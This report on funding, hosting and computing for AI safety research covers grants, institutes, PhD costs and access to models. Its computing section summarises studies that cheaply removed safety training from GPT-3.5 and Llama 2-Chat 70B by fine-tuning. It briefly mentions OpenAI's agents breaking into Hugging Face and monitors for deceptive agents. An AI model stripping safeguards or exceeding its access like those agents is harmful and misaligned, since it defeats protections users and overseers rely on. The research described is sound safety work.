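In June 2026, researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small organisation working on alignment theory, founded a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a start-up was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute, leads it. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a main office in Berkeley and other staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

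In the week of 10 July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). It is the funder's largest ever AI safety grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and on how much computing power the work needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the grant's confirmation.

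The founders considered joining a leading laboratory, which would have solved their access and security problems. They decided against it partly because they may find only evidence that alignment is hard, and they think it is easier to speak out about that from outside. They also believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work on current models would draw them away from their own research.

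Resolution combines several lines of theory with experiments. In "debate", for example, AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can find faults in an answer. Researchers may show with game theory that honest argument is the stable outcome, but this is useless if training never reaches that outcome. The founders expect learning theory, which concerns what a system picks up from its training, to help determine whether it will. Two separate institutes that exchanged ideas every six months would have only four exchanges in two years. Researchers in one organisation can talk every day, although Resolution's remote staff will get less of this benefit.

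The founders give two more reasons for not working in small non-profits. They want to automate much of their research with AI agents, which takes engineers and a lot of computing power. Companies may also refuse to share their newest models with an institute that can't afford strong security, whereas a larger institute can spread that cost over many projects.

Resolution's case against universities is mainly about speed and pay. It expects universities to keep doing good research, but at "academic speed", while AI companies advance with more resources and faster feedback. It pays salaries well above academic and non-profit norms, though it won't match the equity that leading laboratories offer. Daniel Murfet, one of its founders, had already left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

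These arguments are plausible, but Resolution is four months old, and it is too early to know whether size and speed will produce better research. Its growth also disadvantages other hosts. It recruited from the government team that ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. The founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and reduce opportunities for beginners. In the earlier worked example, an institute that hired 20 of the 150 available mentors and gave them no juniors would remove 40 of the 300 places. Resolution's small budget for grants to others might offset part of the loss.

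Resolution does not have to persuade a philosophy faculty to approve its appointments, but Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind about funding Resolution, the effect could be much like a hiring freeze.

### Where there is no host to choose

Governments in North America, Europe and Asia had already set up AI safety institutes when *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Africa, but no African country had an institute or office dedicated to AI safety. Researchers there therefore had no specialised host to consider, although African countries did have teams that respond to computer security incidents. Only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

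Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, an annual forum under the African Union, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They point to Kenya's 2022 elections, when altered audio clips and automated social media accounts spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions. Testers in London or San Francisco may not speak the languages involved, and their employers have other priorities. Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly enough to include labour markets and environmental harm, so an institute covering all of this would need economists and lawyers as well as people who test models.

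The continent already has people who could begin the work. The paper's 25 authors come from 14 institutions, including the University of Cape Town and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. Without a dedicated institute, however, a funder who wants tests in 25 languages has to assemble a team from organisations that mainly do something else. An institute under the African Union would have more influence with governments, but many of them would first have to agree on its powers and budget. An existing university could start sooner and grant degrees, though other countries might see it as one nation's project. A sensible compromise would be to start the language tests at two or three universities and transfer them to a continental institute once governments have agreed on one.

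### Signs that a host is failing

A hiring freeze is the clearest warning sign, and it is most dangerous where contracts are short. Organisers should ask how many contracts end in the next twelve months and whether the host will let them replace staff who leave. FHI's junior researchers had good prospects elsewhere, so they did not have to wait for the institute to recover.

Unfilled posts may only reflect cautious hiring or a lack of candidates. However, the host is the more likely cause if the money is in place and a candidate has accepted, but no contract arrives for months. A growing unspent grant balance is also a warning of trouble with the host. Organisers can measure the problem early, without access to the host's private discussions, by recording the number of days between a funder's approval and the first payment the researchers can make. They can also note small losses of control.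 FHI lost the ability to update its own website in 2022, two years before it closed.

Dependence on one person is easier to miss while that person is doing well. GovAI's affiliation with Oxford depended on one man's appointment. Resolution's founders cite Irving's and Murfet's scientific reputations as a reason theorists will join, so Resolution would be vulnerable if either left early. A department can have the same weakness if only one professor is willing to supervise students in AI safety.

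An organiser can reduce these risks before signing anything. The agreement with the host should state who approves appointments and how long approval may take. It should also let the group take its remaining grant money to another host if the arrangement ends, which the funder must agree to as well. The organiser should appoint a deputy who can sign contracts and knows the funders, and should do so early in case the founder leaves for a better job.

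## Raising money and matching it to the length of a career

A host can give a researcher a desk and a contract but usually needs outside money to pay the salary. A doctorate takes four to six years, but many AI safety research grants last only one to three, so a professor who uses one to fund a student has to find more money before the student can finish. How serious this is depends on the kind of grant and how likely the funder is to renew it.

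### What each kind of grant buys

A PhD fellowship pays a student's living costs and sometimes tuition. Students apply for it themselves, so they can work on AI safety even if their professor has no grant for the subject. Some fellowships are shorter than the degree. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds students who study how AI systems cooperate. According to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, the foundation offers up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus budgets for computing and conferences, for at most three years. A student on a five-year course would need other funding for at least two years.

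A project grant pays for a specific piece of research, including the salaries of the people who do it. For example, the Challenge Fund described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university £80,000 a year, including pension, taxes and overhead, the smallest grant would pay for seven and a half months of their work and the largest for two and a half years.

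Core funding supports a whole organisation and lets it decide whom to hire and what to study. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. FAR.AI, another research non-profit, raised its core funding from several sources. Its supporters committed over $30 million in 2025, and the main ones included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several funders makes it easier to survive the loss of one, but each may want its own application and reports.

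A funded professorship lasts longest. The donor usually gives the university an endowment, which the university invests and draws on each year. If we assume that a professor and a small research budget cost $300,000 a year, and that the university spends 4% of the endowment annually, the donor has to give $7.5 million. Under other assumptions, a permanent post will still cost many times its yearly budget. In return, the professor can supervise successive generations of students without asking the donor for a renewal.

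Supporting academics who already have posts is much cheaper. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025), the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered more than $18 million in AI2050 fellowships to 28 scholars, an average of about $640,000 each. Seven were senior and 21 were early in their careers. The 2026 group also has 28 members, according to ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. The programme covers uses of AI in biology and medicine as well as safety, so only part of this money supports AI safety research.

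### Why short grants suit some people better than others

Suppose a doctorate takes five years and a professor has a 70% chance of renewing each grant. With two-year grants, the professor needs two renewals and has a 49% chance of paying the student without a break. With one-year grants, the professor needs four renewals, and the chance falls to 24%. A failed renewal does not always end a doctorate, because universities often help students whose funding runs out, for instance by giving them paid teaching, though this leaves them less time for research.

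The timing of admissions makes this worse, because most new doctoral students start in the autumn. If a two-year grant begins in January and the student arrives in September, only 16 months of the grant remain, unless the funder agrees to a later start.

A short grant is better suited to a postdoctoral researcher, an engineer, or a student already halfway through a doctorate. It can also pay for a first experiment that helps a team win a larger grant. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a group of four American universities, uses its seed grants this way. In August 2026 it gave just over $515,000 to five projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*).

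### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, shows what project grants can do quickly and what other funding has to cover. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, and applicants had six weeks to submit a short first proposal. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

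The institute judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. It shortlisted 101 and gave each team four weeks with a "research sponsor" to improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received money. That was about one in 13 of all applications and six in ten of those shortlisted. The two-stage process spared most unsuccessful applicants the work of writing a full proposal.

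By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, and the 60 projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government. The public funders include UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Canadian and Australian government bodies. The corporate supporters are OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and others also contribute.

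Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, but the total awarded to the first 60 projects is less clear. The government described the £27 million as available for research, while the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that the first round awarded over £27 million. Some of the money may have been intended for later rounds, so the total is a poor guide to the size of a typical grant.

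Many of the winners already had secure jobs. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, professors of economics, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. A grant of a year or two can redirect the work of professors like these because their salaries don't depend on it. Any students or postdoctoral researchers they hire will need another source of money when the grant ends.

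The payment rules also favour established hosts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the fund pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A small non-profit that spends £40,000 a month and is paid two months after the end of each month would need about £120,000 of its own money to keep going. A large university could easily cover this, but a new institute might be unable to pay salaries.

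Both February announcements promised a second round in summer 2026. The project described its first round as a success, but the second had not opened by mid-August, when the project's website listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute does expect to offer other academic grants, but a professor who had planned in February to hire with money from the second round would have had to find another funder or delay the hire.

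#### The Canadian projects

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds four more projects through the same coalition. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The sums are presumably in Canadian dollars. The first year totals $660,000, so if the $1 million in the headline is exact and covers only these grants, the remaining $340,000 would pay for a second year for only two of the four projects.

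Three of the four project leaders hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, awards for researchers at Canadian institutions. One of them, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, wants to estimate the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never observe them. Another, Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, uses game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave. A long doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute helped pay for Jin's training before she obtained her university post, and a one-year grant now supports a project there. Because the short grant came after the fellowship and the post, it does no harm to her career, though it may still be too short for a new student in her group.

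### How much depends on a few donors

Coefficient Giving spends much more on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding than the government programmes described so far. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. It has also become faster at making grants. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. By comparison, the Alignment Project took more than five months to announce its grants after its application deadline.

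*AI safety funder bulletin*, an informal guide for people seeking money, estimates what 11 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. These are six of them.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
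| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of the figures are guesses. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving differs from the funder's own $351 million, perhaps because the two count different categories of grant. The forecast for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is double the amount for the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Even so, Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 11 funders' total in 2025 and a little over half of the total expected in 2026.

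Coefficient Giving has become somewhat less dependent on its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That sum covers all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

More donors won't make the field's funding much more secure if their money has the same origin. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan argues that the money for checking AI companies is coming to depend on the market value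 of those companies. The OpenAI Foundation has the same exposure because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. If AI shares fell sharply, several funders could cut their grants in the same year, and an institute that had spread its funding among them could lose most of it.

Coefficient Giving nonetheless wants organisations to expand before this money arrives, because hiring and planning take time. That makes sense for an institute that can reassign its staff or shrink again, but it is riskier for a university that admits doctoral students expecting gifts in 2028 to fund them.

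#### Smaller and public sources

Schmidt Sciences provided $10 million for 27 projects in the first round of its AI Safety Science programme (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Its 2026 call offered grants of up to $1 million and of $1 million to $5 million, each for one to three years, with decisions planned for summer 2026. The foundation prefers the larger projects and teams that combine several laboratories, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. A three-year grant could support a student through the second half of a doctorate, and a team with several professors has more ways to support the student when the grant ends.

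Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the smaller AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. It later gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included the University of Toronto, Morgan State University and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The fund intends to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent problems, so it is unlikely to provide core funding or doctoral places.

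In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave TRAILS the $20 million from which it makes its seed grants. TRAILS mostly studies trust in AI, its effects on society and its governance, and relatively little of that work concerns the alignment of the most capable models. In July 2026 NSF announced the first awards of its CyberAICorps training programme, which expands a scholarship scheme for cybersecurity students to include AI. Universities use the awards for scholarships, internships and research under a professor, and graduates are expected to work in government. Security skills are scarce in AI safety, so some of these graduates could help fill that gap. The programme changes what NSF supports, but it does not show whether NSF's total spending on AI safety has risen or fallen.

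### The Future of Life Institute's fellowship

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has funded doctoral and postdoctoral researchers since 2021. Its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship came closer than most grants to matching the length of a doctorate. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists five years of tuition and fees, a yearly stipend of $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. The fellowship could be extended, and the institute also refunded shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes.

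The institute names 17 fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2026, eight of them in the first class. Six studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and the others were at universities including Oxford, Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich. Three members of the 2022 class, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, each at a different university, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI systems with human feedback. The institute also lists among its results a 2023 survey by Yawen Duan, a member of the 2026 class. The fellowship almost certainly did not pay for that survey, so a list of fellows' papers overstates what the fellowship funded.

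In 2026 the Future of Life Institute paused all its fellowships, including one for doctoral students of AI governance in the United States and China and a postdoctoral fellowship that paid $80,000 a year. According to its notice, *Fellowships*, the institute will accept no applications in autumn 2026, is reassessing the programme's direction, and has no date for a return. The notice contains nothing about cuts for existing fellows. The pause most affects people who planned to start a doctorate in 2027, whose universities will still be accepting applications in autumn 2026.

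A funder can choose who bears this kind of risk. Suppose it has $2 million this year and each student costs $80,000 a year for five years. It could set aside all of it to fund five students through their doctorates. If the funder then closed, all five could still finish. Or it could fund 25 students for one year and hope to raise the rest. If it closed after that year, they would need another $8 million to finish. The second approach starts five times as many careers, but the funder should offer it only if the university or another donor has agreed to take over the funding.

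Fellows also had to promise half of their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, to a charity if they joined a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of finishing. The institute argues that even safety jobs at these companies do net harm, because the companies are racing to build very powerful AI without pressing for strong, binding regulation. The condition may keep some graduates in universities and public institutes, but it may also discourage good applicants who disagree with the institute or don't yet know where they can do the most useful work.

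### What one doctoral student costs

Tuition is the largest uncertainty in the cost of a five-year doctorate. The table shows the cost at three assumed levels of tuition and fees, using the Future of Life Institute's stipend and assuming that the institute pays the $10,000 research fund every year.

| Tuition and fees per year | Stipend for five years | Tuition and fees for five years | Research fund for five years | Total |
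|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $200,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $325,000 |
| $30,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If the institute paid the research fund only once, each total would be $40,000 lower. Oregon State University's notice for applicants, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, could be read to mean that the $40,000 a year had to cover tuition, fees and stipend together. In that case the institute would have paid at most $250,000, and the university or the student would have had to find the rest. An organiser should settle such questions in writing before admitting anyone.

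A short research fellowship costs less per person than a doctorate but may cost more per month. OpenAI's five-month fellowship provides a stipend, computing and a workspace in Berkeley, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), which gives no amounts. If the stipend were $8,000 a month, computing cost $10,000, and the office and staff cost another $10,000, one place would cost $60,000, or $12,000 a month. The doctoral student in the middle row costs $400,000, or about $6,700 a month.

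On these assumptions, one doctorate costs as much as six or seven short fellowships. The fellowships are good value for a funder who wants to find out which newcomers are suited to research, or needs a small project done this year. A doctorate gives one person time to learn a subject deeply and qualify for academic jobs. The monthly comparison makes a doctorate look slightly better value than it is, since doctoral students spend part of their time on courses and teaching. Neither calculation measures the cost per career changed.

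Doctoral students can do useful research long before they graduate, as the 2023 paper by three of the 2022 fellows shows, and they can change direction as models improve. Some funders may still think that five years is too long to wait. Coefficient Giving believes that AI could transform society within the next few years, and a student who starts in 2027 would not graduate until 2032. If timelines are that short, the stronger argument against doctorates is that first-year students need a lot of supervision, which takes time that experienced researchers could spend on people who are ready to work now.

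### Money from AI companies

Company money can pay for research that would otherwise not happen. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total, on terms that leave it little room to favour particular applicants. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant. OpenAI states that the grant created no new selection process, did not influence the existing one, and only allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already approved. The dates support this account, since the fund had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and OpenAI's contribution was announced the following February.

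Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already members of the coalition when the fund opened. The fund's rules let all funders review and score full applications by their own criteria, although the final panel had to be independent of the research sponsors who had helped the applicants. The fund has published nothing to indicate that a company used this power to help or block a project. But OpenAI's assurance covers only OpenAI, and the fund could answer the question for all funders by publishing which of them scored which applications.

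An association founded by AI companies now manages the AI Safety Fund, which has corporate donors and supports outside tests of those companies' technology. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over. The fund's recipients include independent groups such as Apollo Research, which is building monitors for AI agents that might deceive their users. The change of manager removes a layer of protection against pressure from donors, but it is not evidence that the recipients' results are unreliable.

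Companies can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, even if they don't interfere with the results. The AI Safety Fund's calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, so a researcher who wanted to study whether companies keep their safety promises would have struggled to fit any of them. OpenAI has even more influence over its own fellowship because it sets the priority topics and supplies the mentors. Grants of computing credits can also steer research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own training service, for safety research on open-weight models. Researchers can use the credits to run experiments but not to pay salaries.

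This evidence shows who could influence research, but not how often anyone does. One test would be to give company-funded and independently funded groups the same question and compare their conclusions. Until someone does that, it seems reasonable to accept company money for work that others can repeat, such as a published method for monitoring AI agents. Company money is harder to justify for an assessment of the donor. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood receives large grants from Coefficient Giving, so it has less need to please OpenAI.

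Recipients can protect themselves through the grant agreement. It should guarantee their right to publish without the donor's approval and require the donor to pay for the whole project in advance or place the money with an independent administrator. Otherwise a company could punish an unwelcome result by stopping the next payment. In The Alignment Project, the British government uses a standard agreement that applicants cannot negotiate, but the programme's other funders may set different terms. Two teams could therefore have different rights, and each should find out whose agreement it is signing before it hires anyone.

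## Getting computing power and access to the strongest models

Besides salaries, technical researchers need a model to experiment on and, unless its maker runs it for them, processors to run it. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Computing centres measure use in GPU hours, so ten GPUs running for a day supply 240 GPU hours.

### What different experiments cost

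The amount of computing power researchers need depends on what they have to do to the model. It varies widely across three studies of how people can remove a language model's safety training or stop others from removing it.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-3.5 Turbo using only paid access to OpenAI's interface, which let customers train the model further on their own examples. Training it on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with almost any harmful request. The researchers could measure this change in behaviour but could not look inside the model to see what had caused it.

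In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from an open-weight Meta model with 70 billion parameters, using one GPU and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Meta cannot screen training examples or close accounts, as OpenAI can, when people run the model on their own computers.

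In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a possible defence by removing text useful for making biological weapons from the training data. They had to train models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

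A common rule is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, which gives 2.3 × 10²² calculations for one such model. An Nvidia H100, the GPU researchers often use as a yardstick, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, so training takes about 16,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, one model costs about $40,000, and the team trained several.

Companies work on a far larger scale. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly 900 times as many. Britain's most powerful public computer would need nearly four months to do that, even if it had no other users. Outsiders therefore cannot expect to train a model of that size to see how its behaviour develops, but few safety questions require it.

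### Computing time in Britain

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers free time on Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the government's *AI Research Resource*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, so it could supply at most 48 million GPU hours a year. Zenith, which opened in 2026, uses AMD chips. In January the government had promised £36 million to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*.

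A safety group would normally start with the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. That is equivalent to nearly five GPUs running day and night, which is plenty for experiments like those on Meta's model but too little to train even one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. UKRI accepts applications from universities, charities and other non-profits at any time through an online portal. The work must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

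Getting more than that is harder. The Rapid Access route offers 20,000 hours, but only to small and medium-sized organisations developing products. The AI Open Access route offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project, from a total of up to 8 million. It closed on 17 July 2026 and came with no funding, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. A university group that needed 16,000 hours would have been above the limit for the smaller allocation and below the minimum for AI Open Access.

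The large route was also meant for using AI in science. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists priorities including materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". Safety was not a listed priority, though a safety group could have tried to apply under the last of these.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) that the government commissioned from the consultants London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities had used AIRR for 414 projects, and there had been enough capacity for everyone. The evaluation also found early signs that capacity was limiting demand, partly because a government venture fund now gives computing time to start-ups. The government plans to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030.

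A second commissioned report, by Technopolis, predicts that British demand for AI computing will grow from 33–40 billion H100 hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. These totals look unreliable, because Isambard-AI's maximum output is about 0.1% of the lower figure, yet the report estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of demand. The report's survey is more useful for a university planning its own computers. It found that academics get just under a third of their computing from national facilities, though this is probably an overestimate because current users of those facilities were more likely to respond.

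### Computing time in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches American researchers with computers that federal agencies, universities and companies already own. Since its pilot began in January 2024, it has supported over 800 projects with help from more than 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation.

NAIRR's capacity is hard to state because most owners lend only some of their machines' time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the computers in the initial pilot were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But the time set aside for AI projects allowed for only 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which all those computers could do in about ten days at full power. NAIRR has since added resources, so its present capacity is probably larger.

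The pilot's rules suit safety groups better than those of Britain's large route. Its call for proposals named research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as a focus area, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Researchers and educators at American universities, non-profits and government bodies could apply, as could start-ups with federal grants, but all applicants needed an institutional email address. Teams that applied by the 15th of a month would get an answer by the end of that month, and awards lasted a year. According to UCR Research Computing's *KB008*, newcomers can start with a small project to test their code, and NAIRR also offers credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

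NAIRR still lacks permanent legal status, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*). In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). That $7 million a year pays for a website, user support, training and coordination, which makes NAIRR easier to use, but it does not pay for another supercomputer.

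Researchers can also apply for time on some machines. Georgia Tech reserves at least 90% of the capacity of its new computer, Nexus, for researchers across the country, who apply through peer review, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy*. Other machines serve particular universities. New York opened its Empire AI Beta system to the state's leading universities in August 2026, and Harvard's Kempner Institute was expanding its cluster to 1,144 GPUs that spring, as Harvard University's *Massive increase of computing power for Kempner Institute* reports. That is about a fifth as many chips as Isambard-AI has. An organiser choosing a host should therefore ask which computers its researchers can use without a national application.

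### Nvidia's pledge to British research

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. The company will provide $50 million worth a year for five years.

Nvidia says most of the donated computing will support the wider British safety and security community. Three named recipients will share the rest: BOLD, a laboratory led by Oxford; SOFAIR, a laboratory led by UCL; and Imperial College London. BOLD works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people, and SOFAIR works on new open-source designs for AI. Some of this work is closer to capabilities research, though Nvidia says the donated computing will go only to safety and security.

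The gift is time on Nvidia chips in Britain, which Nvidia will pay its partner companies there to provide. It includes no salaries and no access to other companies' closed models. Nvidia had yet to agree on the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms, and it did not explain how a group outside the three universities could apply. Two ministers praised the donation in Nvidia's announcement, but neither added public money or said who would allocate the computing time. Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit when its student newspaper covered the news a week later (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*).

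The amount of computing $50 million buys depends on the price Nvidia uses to value it. At $2.50 per GPU hour, it would be 20 million hours a year, about two fifths of Isambard-AI's maximum output. At $5, it would be 10 million hours. Either amount would make a large difference to British safety groups, which now compete for public computing with researchers in every other science.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the work. The programme includes research that uses Nvidia's own software for running AI agents securely, and British researchers who build their tools on its systems may find it hard to switch later. As with other company funding, an independent administrator and a guaranteed right to publish would reduce the risk of bias.

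### Using models that companies keep closed

University researchers can usually buy access to commercial models on the same terms as other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give outside researchers free credits, and OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 per project. That is thousands of times what the GPT-3.5 experiment cost, but a study of AI agents that work for hours on each task could use it up quickly.

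Customers can count how often a model lies or refuses, but they cannot examine its parameters. Some companies show users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders cannot search the full reasoning for signs of cheating. If a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it.

In 2026, companies released some of their strongest models, or those models' full ability to find and exploit security flaws, only to organisations they had chosen. Money was therefore not always enough to get access. A university group that wants to study such a model has to persuade the company to give it access, and other researchers can't check the group's results unless the company gives them access too.

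Governments are in a stronger position to get access. Carrillo also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has confirmed it will test new models from leading developers, including OpenAI, before release. Academics who work with the institute may be able to help design these tests, but they should agree beforehand on what they can publish.

### Protection for people who test in good faith

Safety researchers often try to make a model break its own rules, which companies' terms of service commonly forbid. A company may close a researcher's account halfway through a study, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit. The risk is greatest for students and small institutes, which seldom have their own lawyers.

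In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows agreed rules for reporting flaws. Researchers need both protections, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access to the model.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, so companies could limit the promises to people who register in advance, report what they find and leave other users' data alone. But a company that decides who qualifies could exclude its critics. An independent body should therefore review applicants or at least hear appeals.

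Existing American law gives researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it fits less well with tests of whether a model flatters or deceives its users. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on generative AI. It concluded that the difficulties researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

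Until companies make binding promises, a university should ask for written permission before any test that might break a model's terms of use. It should also keep a record of what its researchers did, in case the company later objects.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using open-weight models, which they can examine, alter and keep. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, which seems short compared with the time academic research takes. If a group picks the best open-weight model available and publishes its results nine months later, those results will describe what the best closed models could do 13 months earlier. If it had used the best closed model, its results would still be nine months out of date. The group could reduce this delay more by automating its experiments,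 so that it can repeat them on each new model, than by getting access to a closed one.

Four months matters little to someone developing a method, such as a way to detect deception from a model's internal activity, if the method also works on later models. It matters even less to studies of open-weight models themselves, like the one on Meta's model.

The delay is more serious for anyone studying what the newest models can do. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, defenders need to know at once. Epoch AI estimates that they have about four months before people can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. Outside tests of the closed model would let defenders use that time to prepare.

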